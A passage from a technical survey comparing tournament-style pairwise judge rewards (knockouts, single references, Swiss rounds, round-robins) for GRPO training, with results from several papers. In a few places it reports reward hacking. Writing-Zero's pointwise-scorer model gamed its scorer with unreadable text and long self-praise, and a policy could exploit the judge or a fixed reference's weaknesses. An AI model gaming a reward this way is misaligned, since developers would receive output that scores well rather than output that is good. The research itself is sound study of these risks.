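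Chen and colleagues found only minor differences between the knockout and a round-robin league on GPQA, with each ahead in some cases. When they ran the league with fewer opponents per candidate, accuracy in groups of 16 stopped improving at four or five opponents, out of a possible 15. This takes 64 to 80 comparisons, compared with 15 for a knockout, but the league's comparisons can all run at the same time, while the knockout needs four successive rounds.

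## Comparing every response with one reference

A knockout gives a clear winner but little information about the responses that lose early. An alternative at about the same cost is to compare every response with a single reference response, y_ref, and use its probability of winning as a score:

s_i = P(y_i ≻ y_ref | x).

Comparing every response with one reference takes N comparisons if the reference comes from outside the group and N−1 if it is one of the N responses. For eight responses judged in both orders, that is 16 or 14 calls, compared with 56 for a round-robin. No comparison depends on the result of another, so they can all run at once. But the judge never compares the other responses with each other, so the ranking's accuracy depends on how well a response's result against the reference predicts its results against the rest.

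### When the reference changes the ranking

Under the Bradley–Terry model with exact probabilities, the assumption holds because the score σ(r_i − r_ref) rises with r_i whatever the value of r_ref. Every reference therefore gives the same ranking.

When every response is compared with one reference, a joint-input model may be unnecessary. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a pointwise scorer to compute the probability that a response is preferred to the reference, by subtracting the reference's score from the response's and applying the sigmoid function σ. A joint-input model is worth the extra computation only if it judges more accurately or captures preferences that no set of scores can represent. If it captures such preferences, the ranking of responses can change with the choice of reference.

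The four-response example without a cycle shows how. Each row below uses a different response as the reference, which gets 0.50 against itself.

| Reference | A | B | C | D | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | A, then a three-way tie |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A, B, C, D |
| C | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | B, A, C, D |
| D | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B, C, A, D |

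The mean win rates from a full round-robin give the order B, A, C, D. Only using C as the reference reproduces this order. Using B puts A first, using D reverses the order of A and C, and using A doesn't rank the other three. With D as the reference, GRPO would give A an advantage of −0.56, compared with 0.33 from the round-robin's mean win rates. Training would then discourage the one response that beats all the others. The judge made no mistakes here, so repeating the comparisons would not help.

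### Loss of resolution

Even if the Bradley–Terry model holds, responses in a group have nearly equal chances of beating a reference that is much better or worse than all of them. The slope of σ is p(1 − p), where p is the response's chance of beating the reference, so it falls from 0.25 when their scores are equal to 0.045 when their scores are three points apart. If two responses' scores differ by half a point and the reference lies midway between them, their win probabilities differ by 12.4 percentage points. If the reference lies three points below that midpoint, the difference is only 2.3 percentage points, and an error of two or three percentage points in the judge's probabilities could reverse their order. GRPO's division by the standard deviation widens the gap again but magnifies the error by the same factor.

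A judge that returns only a verdict gives each response a single win or loss. If the judge reasons first, even a probability read from it can be close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning often settles the verdict before the judge writes it. *RRC* reports this for pairwise judges and measures it in a pointwise judge that reasons before giving a label, where about 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

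With hard verdicts, comparing each response with the reference divides the group into winners and losers but doesn't rank the responses within either set. If k of eight responses beat an outside reference, the method orders k(8 − k) of the 28 pairs, or 16 at most. If all eight win or all eight lose, their rewards are identical and the prompt gives GRPO no training signal.

For best-of-n selection, this makes comparing with one reference much worse than a knockout. Suppose, as before, that the best of eight responses beats each of the others with probability 0.85 and the others are equally good. A knockout returns the best response 61% of the time. If the developer compares seven responses with a randomly chosen eighth and returns one of the winners at random, or the reference if nothing beats it, this also takes seven comparisons but returns the best response only 25% of the time. With exact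 probabilities, either method would return the best response every time.

In ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues tried comparing every response with a single reference, which trained a weaker model than their round-robin did. They identify loss of resolution as the weakness of using a single reference.

### How strong the reference should be

By these calculations, the best reference is about as good as the responses. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a leaderboard of 22 language models. It ranked the models by comparing every pair on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, then ranked them again with each model in turn as the reference.

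With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. The ranking it produced had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the round-robin ranking and reversed 5 of the 231 pairs of models. The worst reference was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with a correlation of 0.818 and 21 reversed pairs. Weak references also did badly. In a smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval, Falcon 40B Instruct gave a correlation of only 0.600.

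The reason is the loss of resolution described above. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons did not help to rank the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also measured how often two models received different verdicts against the same reference on the same prompt. They did so 45.5% of the time with o3 as the reference and 61.1% with o3 Mini, the highest of the 22 references. Even with o3 Mini, 39% of pairs received the same verdict, because the judge could choose among only five, from a clear loss to a clear win.

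These shares matter more than the correlations for reinforcement learning, because a response in training often gets only one verdict, while a leaderboard averages over 750 prompts. Ties may be even more common in a GRPO group, since responses from one model probably differ less than responses from 22 models.

The loss looks smaller when the rankings are compared with human judgments. The round-robin ranking had a correlation of 0.495 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, and the 22 single-reference rankings averaged 0.480. The choice of reference still mattered, since using o3 as the reference gave a correlation of only 0.324. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative references, so a developer could run a similar check before training.

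### Where the reference comes from

The reference affects how much text the system has to generate, and whether the comparison stays informative as the model in training improves.

| Reference | Extra generation | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Random member of the group | none | automatic, every step |
| Greedy response from the current policy | at most one response per prompt | every step |
| Response from a frozen earlier policy | one response per prompt, before training | when the policy wins too often |
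| Answer from a stronger model or a person | one answer per prompt, before training | when the policy catches up |

A model produces a greedy response by always choosing its most likely next token. Using this response as the reference depends less on chance than using a random member of the group, which could be the best or worst response. It requires no extra generation if it counts as one of the N responses, as it did in ArenaRL. References prepared before training don't have to be generated at each step, and a system can also reuse some of the judge's computation on them.

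A reference answer from a stronger model or a person sets a target for the policy. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), the report on a small general-purpose model, describes a training stage with a binary reward for beating a reference answer. With win-or-lose verdicts, if the reference is far above the policy's level, every response in some groups will lose, so such a reference works best when the policy can already win some comparisons.

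Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, used a "ground-truth" answer as the reference and the judge's probability as the reward. They averaged the probability over both orders, so a response identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5. They consider the flattening of σ an advantage because once a response is far ahead of the reference, further improvement hardly raises the reward. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the two are close, and the policy gains less from exploiting the judge.

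That argument applies to PPO, the algorithm they used, but much less to GRPO, which rescales the rewards for each prompt to the same spread. References also cause a separate problem for PPO, which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward of an unfinished response. The value model must either read the reference, which the policy isn't given, or predict the result of a comparison with a reference it isn't given. GRPO avoids this problem because it uses the group's average reward instead of a value model.

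The policy's average win rate shows when a prepared reference needs replacing. If each response beats the reference 80% of the time, independently of the others, all eight responses in a group win on 17% of prompts. At a win rate of 90% this happens on 43% of prompts, and at 95% on 66%. With hard verdicts, those prompts are wasted. A developer who uses probabilities can wait longer before replacing the reference, though at 95% the slope of σ is less than a fifth of its maximum. Prompts differ in difficulty, so it makes sense to replace references prompt by prompt.

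### Writing-Zero: a random member of the group

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models for creative writing, mostly in Chinese, using a random response from each group as the reference. Their judge writes criteria suited to the prompt and the two responses, then a critique, and then a score from 0 to 10 for each response.

Jia and colleagues built the judge from Qwen3-32B-Base, using about 10,000 pairs of writing samples with known preferences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet critiqued 1,000 of the pairs in both orders, and they kept the 500 pairs on which both critiques agreed with the known preference. They fine-tuned the judge on these critiques, then trained it with reinforcement learning to give the preferred response the higher score. A correct verdict earned less than the full reward if the two scores were under two points apart.

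To train the writing model, they compared each response in a group with the randomly chosen reference and set

R_i = +1 if y_i scores higher than y_ref in every vote, and −1 otherwise.

A tie or a split vote counts as a loss. Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO) uses R_i directly as the advantage, without subtracting the group's mean or dividing by its standard deviation. Because the reference is random, wins and losses should roughly balance over many groups, but not necessarily within one.

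If there are no ties, the average of R_i over all opponents in the group is 2b_i − 1, where b_i is the response's mean win rate. BRPO therefore estimates the same quantity as a round-robin, but from one opponent per response. In a group of 16, this takes 15 comparisons instead of 120. For a response whose true win rate is 50%, the standard error of the estimated win rate is 0.5 with one opponent, compared with 0.13 with all 15.

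An unusually strong or weak reference gives nearly every response the same reward. Jia and colleagues therefore drop a prompt if

|sum of R_i| / N > 0.6.

A group of 16 passes only if it has 4 to 12 wins. If the judge ranked every group consistently, 7 of the 16 possible references would fail, so the system would discard 44% of prompts after generating and judging their responses. A noisier judge would split wins and losses more evenly, so the system would discard fewer prompts. Because discarded prompts also use comparisons, the overall saving is smaller than the reduction from 120 comparisons per group to 15.

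They trained two models this way, Writing-Zero from the base model and Writing-R1 from a model already fine-tuned on writing examples. For comparison, they also trained both starting models using GRPO with a pointwise scorer.

| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, pointwise scorer | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
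| Fine-tuned model, pointwise scorer | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Writing-R1 | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Which reward worked better depends on the test. WritingBench is a public benchmark, while the in-house test uses a separate scorer trained on human preferences for its 211 prompts. Jia and colleagues discount the WritingBench score of 8.87 because the responses of the model that earned it had become largely unreadable. That model also wrote an average of 417 units of text per response explaining how well it had met the request, compared with 58 for Writing-Zero.

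Human raters compared the models on 166 prompts. They preferred Writing-R1 to the fine-tuned model it started from on 47 prompts, preferred the fine-tuned model on 13, and rated the two equal on 106. They preferred Writing-R1 to the version trained with the pointwise scorer on 28 prompts, preferred that version on 18, and rated the two equal on 120, a difference that could be due to chance.

The pairwise judge provided the better reward even though it was less accurate. On two sets of writing preferences, it agreed with the labels 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the pointwise scorer. The scorer had far more training data, and Jia and colleagues stopped training the judge early because it had become too slow. The judge's mistakes may have been harder to exploit, or a reward limited to +1 and −1 may have left less to gain from exploiting them. The experiment cannot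 separate these explanations, because the two setups differ in the judge, the form of the reward and the training algorithm. It also has no round-robin, so it shows that comparing responses with a single random reference can train a good writing model, but not how much accuracy is lost by doing so.

### Several references

Comparing each response with several references reduces the influence of any one of them. A response's score is the share of references it beats, so hard verdicts give n + 1 possible scores with n references, instead of two with a single reference. With eight independent references, the standard error for an evenly matched response is 0.18, close to the 0.19 for a round-robin among eight responses.

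That precision takes many comparisons: 64 for eight responses against eight references. The round-robin takes 28, because each of its comparisons contributes to the scores of two responses. References save comparisons only if n is below (N − 1)/2, which means at most 3 references for a group of eight responses, 7 for 16 and 31 for 64.

*RRC* compares three of these rewards by training Llama 3.1 8B with each, using groups of eight responses and the same 8-billion-parameter judge. The policy reasoned before answering, but the judge read only the answers.

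| Reward | Comparisons per group | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Probability of beating one greedy response | 8 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins in a round-robin | 28 | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against eight frozen responses | 64 | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |

The single greedy reference did worst on all three benchmarks, and more judge calls did not close the gap. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the researchers repeated the single-reference comparisons until they used as many judge calls as the ranking methods, then took majority votes. The single reference's AlpacaEval2 score rose only from 31.4 to 32.8, compared with 36.4 for the round-robin and 35.8 for eight frozen references, so using different opponents evidently helped more than repeating comparisons with the same one.

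Eight frozen references did slightly better than the round-robin in most of the tests, but used more than twice as many comparisons. Even so, training was faster, possibly because the judge can start on a response as soon as it is finished, without waiting for the rest of the group. Using 8 or 16 references gave most of the benefit. With 256, results leveled off or fell slightly, perhaps because many references were near-duplicates.

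Extra references help a leaderboard too, but choosing a good one matters more. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that adding references to a single random one improved the correlation with the round-robin by less than the correlation differed between using a random reference and using the strongest model.

### Frozen or current references

*RRC* and *Writing-Zero* give opposite advice about using references from the current policy. *RRC* argues against it because the references improve along with the policy, so the same response earns a lower reward later in training. A frozen reference keeps the reward for each response fixed. *Writing-Zero* considered using the best response from an earlier group but rejected the idea, because the policy soon surpasses such a reference and learns little from beating it.

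The better choice probably depends on how much the policy improves during training. In *RRC*, training started from a fine-tuned chat model and made moderate gains, so the frozen responses could remain useful comparisons. Writing-Zero started from a base model that scored 1.23 on the in-house test and reached 3.84, so its responses would probably have beaten the base model's almost every time. The moving-target problem is also less serious in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the effect of better references if they lower every reward in the group by the same amount.

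### How the reference changes the training objective

In reinforcement learning, the reference determines what the policy learns to beat. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, set out two possible objectives. One is to beat a fixed policy μ:

maximize over π: the average of P(y ≻ y′), with y sampled from π and y′ from μ,

minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The other is to find a policy that does well against every possible opponent, including the one that beats it most often. A frozen response or a stronger model's answer gives the first objective, with μ reduced to one response per prompt. A random member of the group gives the win rate against the current policy, which is also what a round-robin estimates. A greedy reference changes with the policy but represents only its most typical response.

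A policy trained against a fixed reference can learn to exploit that reference's weaknesses. In the cyclic version of the example, C is the only response that beats A, so if A is the reference, C gets the highest reward and training pushes the policy towards it. But C loses to B 80% of the time and ranks third of the four on mean win rate. The reward doesn't reflect this weakness because it only compares responses with A. Training against the current policy would start to correct the shift towards C if the policy still produced B, since B would win more often as C became common.

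Real references have such weaknesses. If a reference omits a warning or misreads part of the prompt, a response can win by getting that one point right, and improving anything else adds little to the reward. If the references share a weakness across all prompts, such as a dull style, the policy would learn to overdo the opposite.

*RRC*'s results suggest that this need not cause much harm. Its frozen references came from one fixed policy, but the model trained against them still scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval2 than the one trained with a round-robin. A separate judge, GPT-5, compared the models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. But *RRC* used eight references per prompt, which probably share fewer weaknesses than a single one has, so a policy trained against only one fixed response may be more prone to this problem.

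## Sparse tournaments as rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, every response in the group needs a reward, but a knockout tournament ranks most of them only coarsely. With eight responses, four finish with no wins, two with one, the runner-up with two and the winner with three. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, a random draw pairs the two best responses in the first round one time in seven, and the second-best then finishes with no wins, the same as the worst. The fourth-best response loses its first match 43% of the time.

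If the reward is the number of wins, GRPO gives the winner an advantage of 2.02, the finalist 1.07, the two beaten semifinalists 0.12 and the four first-round losers −0.83. If the second-best response meets the best in the first round, training therefore discourages it as strongly as the worst one. Sparse tournaments are designed to grade the whole group more fairly with fewer comparisons than a round-robin. They differ in which responses they pair and how they turn the results into rewards.

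### Rewards from every pair

The first methods to use win rates as rewards did not try to reduce the number of comparisons. Swamy and colleagues sought the von Neumann winner, the randomized choice that has at least an even chance against every opponent. They proved that a developer can find it by training a single model against its own samples, which avoids the instability and extra memory of training two models against each other. One model is enough because the game is symmetric, so two copies that start out identical and follow the same update rule stay identical. In practice, the developer samples several attempts, compares each pair and rewards each attempt with its share of wins.

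In the paper's simulated control tasks, this method learned faster than training with a reward model when a single reward explained the preferences, and about as well when some preferences were randomly flipped. When the preferences contained cycles, it found the randomized solution, while the reward-model method always settled on one fixed behavior.

Wu and colleagues adapted the idea to language models as Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which works in rounds. The current model π_t answers a set of prompts, a preference model estimates each answer's win rate against π_t, and fine-tuning pushes the new model π towards

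log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) = η × (P(y ≻ π_t | x) − 1/2),

where η sets the size of the step. An answer with a 70% win rate should become e^(0.2η) times as likely. The judge was PairRM, a descendant of PairRanker with only 0.4 billion parameters. With 60,000 prompts, SPPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by more than 11 points, to 28.5%. The number of comparisons hardly matters with a judge this small.

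Reducing the number of comparisons matters more for judges that reason. Wang and colleagues used such a judge in Pref-GRPO, which compares eight images in a round-robin and uses their win rates as rewards. On their own benchmark of how faithfully images follow a prompt, the image generator scored 61.3 before training, 63.6 after training with a pointwise scorer and 69.5 after training with win rates. Training with another pointwise scorer lowered the score to 58.8 and made the images oversaturated.

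Wang and colleagues credit the spread of win rates between 0 and 1, which means GRPO does not have to magnify tiny gaps between scores. This can only be part of the explanation, because if eight images are equally good and the judge picks winners at random, their win rates still have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and GRPO stretches that noise to the usual spread. Win rates help if the judge's comparisons are more reliable than the gaps between its scores. The experiment also used different models for the two judges, so it does not isolate the effect of comparing.

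### Random and adaptive opponents

The simplest way to make fewer comparisons is to keep the win rate as the reward but measure it against fewer opponents. If the developer picks the opponents at random, the measured win rate is right on average but noisier. For an evenly matched response in a group of eight, using three opponents instead of all seven raises the standard error from 0.19 to 0.29.

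Some of that noise comes from the random choice of opponents, since one response may face the three strongest members of the group and another the three weakest. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), which selects the best of many solutions rather than training a model, compares each candidate with four random others and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results. These scores give more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, which a raw win rate does not. The method needs 2N comparisons for N candidates, or 16 for a group of eight.

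Adaptive schemes choose opponents based on earlier results, so they can direct comparisons to pairs that are hard to separate. But this biases the raw win rates. A Swiss tournament, for instance, pairs responses with similar records. With eight responses, three rounds and a judge that makes no mistakes, it always ends with one response on three wins, three on two, three on one and one on none. The second-best response wins 67% of its matches, compared with 86% in a round-robin, and the seventh-best wins 33% instead of 14%. The third-best can finish with a single win, level with the seventh, if it meets both of the responses above it.

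Chess tournaments commonly correct for this by breaking ties with the Buchholz score, the total number of wins by a player's opponents. The third-best response in that example would gain from having lost to two strong opponents. A Bradley–Terry fit also adjusts for opponents' strength, but more systematically. The fit remains valid under adaptive pairing because the schedule depends only on earlier verdicts, and the model gives the probability of each new verdict from the two responses' scores alone.

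The fit depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and more heavily when pairs are missing. In the four-response example without a cycle, A beats each of the others with probability 0.55, B beats C with 0.80, and C beats D with 0.60. A developer who compares only A with B, B with C, and C with D gets scores that imply A would beat D 88% of the time, whereas the judge's actual figure is 55%. The scores also rank A first, although B has the highest mean win rate in a round-robin.

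### ArenaRL's five schemes

Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of ranking a group of eight responses. They used the same judge and training settings for each method and called the judge twice per comparison.

The scheme that uses the least compute compares one greedily decoded response with each of the other seven. In each comparison, the judge scores both responses, and the ranking uses those scores instead of wins and losses. The Swiss tournament has three rounds and breaks ties by Buchholz score. Double elimination starts from a random draw.

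The seeded knockout, which Zhang and colleagues chose for their main experiments, ranks the group by comparison with the greedy response, as in the first scheme, and uses that ranking to seed a bracket. The first seed meets the eighth, the second meets the seventh, and so on, with the top two in opposite halves. If the seeding is right and the judge makes no mistakes, the second-best response therefore reaches the final. Responses that survive longer rank higher, and those that lose in the same round are ranked by their scores from all their comparisons, including the one used for seeding. This separates the four first-round losers, which a plain bracket leaves tied, but their order rests on only two comparisons each.

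Whatever the scheme, ArenaRL converts the final ranking into rewards in the same way:

r_i = 1 − rank_i / (N − 1),

where the best response has rank 0. In a group of eight, the rewards fall from 1 to 0 in steps of 1/7, and the advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. This prevents one extreme score from dominating a group. It also gives eight nearly identical responses the same spread of rewards as eight very different ones, so noise in their order still affects training.

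The table shows the trained models' average win rates on travel planning and the fraction of the round-robin's improvement that each scheme achieved. The last two columns separate one of the five subtasks, finding nearby places, from the other four.

| Scheme | Comparisons | Average win rate | Share of round-robin's gain | Nearby places | Average of other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% | – | 29.7% | 13.1% |
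| Single reference | 7 | 27.8% | 69% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% | 72% | 43.0% | 24.6% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% | 84% | 52.4% | 24.6% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% | 98% | 69.9% | 23.2% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9% | 100% | 66.3% | 24.5% |

On the overall average, the seeded knockout achieves nearly all of the round-robin's gain with half the comparisons. But almost all of the difference between the schemes comes from one subtask, finding nearby places. On the other four subtasks, all five schemes finish within 1.4 points of one another, and the seeded knockout is slightly the worst. The single reference does as well as the round-robin on those four, with a quarter of the comparisons.

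On nearby places, the single reference is 25 to 29 points below the two best schemes. Sampling error on 50 test queries, about 7 points for each model, probably does not explain the whole gap, but the gap could still reflect a chance difference between training runs or something particular to that task. The results support the claim that a sparse tournament can train a model about as well as a round-robin, but are much weaker evidence for which sparse tournament to use.

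Zhang and colleagues attribute the seeded knockout's lead to its seeding. Double elimination is the closest comparison, since it also takes 14 matches, but it differs in format as well as in seeding. An unseeded knockout trained under the same settings would isolate the effect of seeding, but their table of schemes does not include one.

The results on group size may be more useful to a developer. With the seeded knockout, the average win rate rose from 20.8% with groups of two to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. A seeded knockout of sixteen takes 30 comparisons, only two more than the round-robin of eight, which reached 32.9%. Comparing more responses sparsely therefore worked much better for almost the same amount of judging. However, groups of sixteen require twice as much generation as groups of eight, and each update learns from twice as many responses, so the two methods were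 not compared at equal total compute.

### Repeated brackets

*Tournament-GRPO* ranks a group of responses without seeding, by running several knockouts with different random draws. It gives a response one point for each match it wins, adds up the points across all the brackets, and rescales the totals so that the best in the group becomes 1 and the worst 0. Each bracket of eight takes seven judge calls, one per match, because the judge compares each pair in only one order.

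The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to search the web and write research reports, using a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family as the judge. They also trained a model with round-robin win rates as rewards. The first two score columns below show the training judge's scores for reports on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks. The last column shows the first-epoch models' scores on medical questions from HealthBench Professional.

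| Reward | Calls per prompt | Hours | First epoch | Second epoch | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bracket | 7 | 59.65 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 51.30 |
| Two brackets | 14 | 62.91 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 52.54 |
| Three brackets | 21 | 67.77 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 51.56 |
| Four brackets | 28 | 73.05 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 51.05 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 88.59 | 46.25 | 50.57 | 51.69 |

After the first epoch, three brackets beat the round-robin by six points with a quarter fewer calls, which *Tournament-GRPO* presents as a favorable trade-off. Much of the ranking reverses after the second epoch, when three brackets fall from first to last among the five rewards and four brackets rise from third to first. Eight brackets, at 56 calls, scored 46.98 after the first epoch and 53.84 after the second. Scores do not rise or fall steadily with the number of brackets after either epoch.

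Each row comes from a single training run, which is understandable because a run took between 1,696 and 3,648 GPU-hours. When the researchers evaluated a set of first-epoch models three times with a different judge, the standard deviations were at most 0.1 points, so evaluation noise is unlikely to have caused the swings. These repeats do not show how much a second training run would differ, but changes of five to nine points between epochs suggest that it could differ a lot.

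A version in which the judge picks two winners from each set of four responses was just as erratic. With eight repeats, it had the lowest first-epoch score of any tournament, 41.17, and the highest second-epoch score, 55.09. The different judge gave this version's first-epoch models 38.6 to 43.1 with one to four repeats, all above the round-robin model's 35.5, although the training judge had scored the model with three repeats below the round-robin model. The researchers suggest that one-against-one contests help early in training, when responses vary widely, and that larger sets help later. But their results with four repeats show the opposite pattern, with the one-against-one version behind after the first epoch and ahead after the second.

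The two-bracket tournament was the only setting in the table that beat the round-robin in all three score columns, and it took half as many calls. It is a reasonable starting point, although a setting picked after seeing the results will tend to look better than it is. The five rewards differ by only 1.5 points on the medical questions.

The number of calls also doesn't fully explain the time saved. Going from one bracket to four added 21 calls per prompt and 13.4 hours. The round-robin made the same 28 calls per prompt as four brackets but took 15.5 hours longer, possibly because its responses were longer.

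Rewards averaged over many random brackets do not converge on round-robin rewards. If the judge makes no mistakes, the best response averages three wins per bracket, the second-best 1.43 and the third-best 1.00, because even a strong response sometimes meets a stronger one early. The table compares the advantages GRPO would compute from these averages with those from round-robin win rates.

| True rank | Round-robin | Many random brackets |
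|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.22 | −0.21 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.46 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.64 |
| 7 | −1.09 | −0.80 |
| 8 | −1.53 | −0.96 |

Brackets concentrate the reward on the winner and distinguish less between the weaker responses. Extra brackets make the rewards more precise but don't change how they are distributed across the responses. This concentration may be an advantage, because a model could learn faster by strongly imitating the best response than by learning from the whole ranking. It is also riskier if the judge is biased toward a style, because a response that wins by using that style gets a larger reward than it would in a round-robin.

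### Live opponents

Zhou and colleagues designed Reasoning Arena for mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The program's rewards are useless to GRPO when all eight responses in a group are right or all eight are wrong, so Reasoning Arena runs tournaments only for those groups. The judge compares the responses by their reasoning, since their outcomes are the same.

In the "live" version, the judge compares each response, as soon as it arrives, with the best, median and worst of the earlier ones, ranked by win rate so far. In a group of eight, the second response has one opponent, the third has two, and each of the remaining five has three, for a total of 1 + 2 + 15 = 18 comparisons instead of 28. Comparisons with the best and worst show whether the new response extends the range, and the comparison with the median shows which half it belongs to.

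Raw win rates would be a poor reward here. A newcomer that falls between the best and the worst responses beats the worst and loses to the best, so its initial win rate is 33% or 67%, depending only on whether it beats the median. Responses that stay at the top, middle or bottom are compared with many later arrivals, while others are never chosen again. The opponents also differ in strength. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response wins 27% of the time if all its opponents are one point stronger and 73% if they are all one point weaker.

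Zhou and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry score β_i to each response, adding a penalty of half the sum of the squared scores. The penalty keeps the scores finite when a response has won or lost every comparison. They then rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.

With so few results, though, this penalty can leave some of the bias in place. Suppose P loses to two strong responses and beats R, while Q loses to R and beats two weak responses. P has won 33% of its comparisons and Q 67%, but the results imply the order P, R, Q. If these seven responses have no other results and each verdict counts as a full win, the penalized fit still puts Q ahead, with a score of 0.17 against −0.17 for P. A weaker penalty would give the right order but make the scores more extreme. The bias is probably smaller in the actual scheme, because most responses meet one strong, one middling and one weak opponent.

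The two methods produced almost equally good models. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model trained with live opponents scored 53.9 and the one trained with the round-robin scored 53.5, compared with 46.3 for training with the answer checker alone. The differences were larger on some individual benchmarks. The round-robin was ahead by about three points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, and live opponents were ahead by 4.4 on the 2026 problems. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 4.4 points is little more than one problem.

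Choosing which groups to judge made a bigger difference than choosing which pairs to compare. A model trained with a round-robin on every group, ignoring the answer checker, scored 51.6. Using tournaments only where the checker could not separate the responses raised the score to 53.5 and reduced the average number of calls per group from 28 to 12.5. Live opponents reduced that average further, to 7.7.

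With ample judge capacity, making fewer calls saved computation but did not make training faster. The average step time was 13.0 with live opponents and 10.4 with the round-robin, probably because the model trained with live opponents wrote longer responses. The two versions also differ in how they convert results into rewards, since the live-opponent version uses fitted scores and the round-robin uses win rates. A round-robin with fitted scores would show how much of the small difference comes from the choice of opponents.

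### Swiss rounds with fitted scores

A more recent paper, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), combines Swiss pairing with a Bradley–Terry fit to train models to repair software. Tests show whether a repair works but do not distinguish between failed attempts, so the model in training acts as its own judge. It receives shortened records of two failed attempts and the correct repair, then picks the attempt that made more progress and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. The Bradley–Terry fit gives strong preferences three times the weight of slight ones.

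For groups of N ≥ 5 attempts, they use ⌈log₂ N⌉ + 2 Swiss rounds, capped at the N − 1 rounds of a full round-robin. Eight attempts take five rounds and 20 comparisons, compared with three rounds and 12 comparisons in ArenaRL's version. With six attempts, the schedule saves no comparisons, because five rounds of three matches cover all 15 pairs.

They also deal with magnified noise. After standardizing the fitted scores, they give no extra reward to attempts within half a standard deviation of the average, and limit the extra reward for the others to between −0.15 and 0.15. Attempts near the middle are the hardest to order with few comparisons, so it makes sense to leave their rewards unchanged. The limit ensures that a failed repair never earns more than a successful one.

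With this method, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from 31.0%. Random extra rewards of the same size gave 30.9%, so the ranking evidently carried useful information. Leaving out the zero-reward zone and the smoothing around it gave 32.0%. Repeated evaluations of the model trained with the full method had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so their 1.2-point gain could be due to chance. The main experiments compare the method with rewards from tests alone, so they do not measure what the eight skipped comparisons would have added.

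### Why fewer comparisons can do as well

When a sparse scheme beats a round-robin, the simplest explanation is chance. The differences between the schemes change sign between epochs in *Tournament-GRPO* and between benchmarks in Reasoning Arena, and in ArenaRL they depend mainly on one subtask. These studies would need several training runs per scheme to show that a sparse tournament is better, and probably as many to show that it is slightly worse.

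The loss from skipping comparisons should also be small, because many comparisons in a round-robin are between responses of very different quality and have predictable results. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a verdict gives about the difference between two scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. A comparison with a 90% favorite therefore gives 36% as much information as an even one. Swiss pairing avoids many of these lopsided comparisons, while tournaments with live opponents include some by design.

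Errors in individual rewards can also average out over many updates, as long as the scheme does not repeatedly favor the same kind of response. A random draw meets this condition. Comparisons with a greedy reference might consistently favor certain styles, and seeding would then give those styles easier opponents. ArenaRL's bracket can correct a bad seed only if the badly seeded response wins its first match.

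### Larger groups

Nearly all of this evidence comes from groups of eight responses, where even a sparse tournament makes a large share of the comparisons in a full round-robin. The table shows how the number of comparisons changes as the group grows.

| Scheme | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 30 | 126 |
| Live opponents | 18 | 42 | 186 |
| Swiss, log₂ N + 2 rounds | 20 | 48 | 256 |
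| Round-robin | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |

A seeded knockout makes half as many comparisons as a round-robin in groups of eight, a quarter as many in groups of 16 and 6% as many in groups of 64. The reduction is largest in the larger groups, for which nobody has tested whether the results hold. ArenaRL's best model used groups of 16, but Zhang and colleagues did not train one with a round-robin of that size, so it is unknown whether a round-robin's 120 comparisons would have improved on that model's 41.8%.

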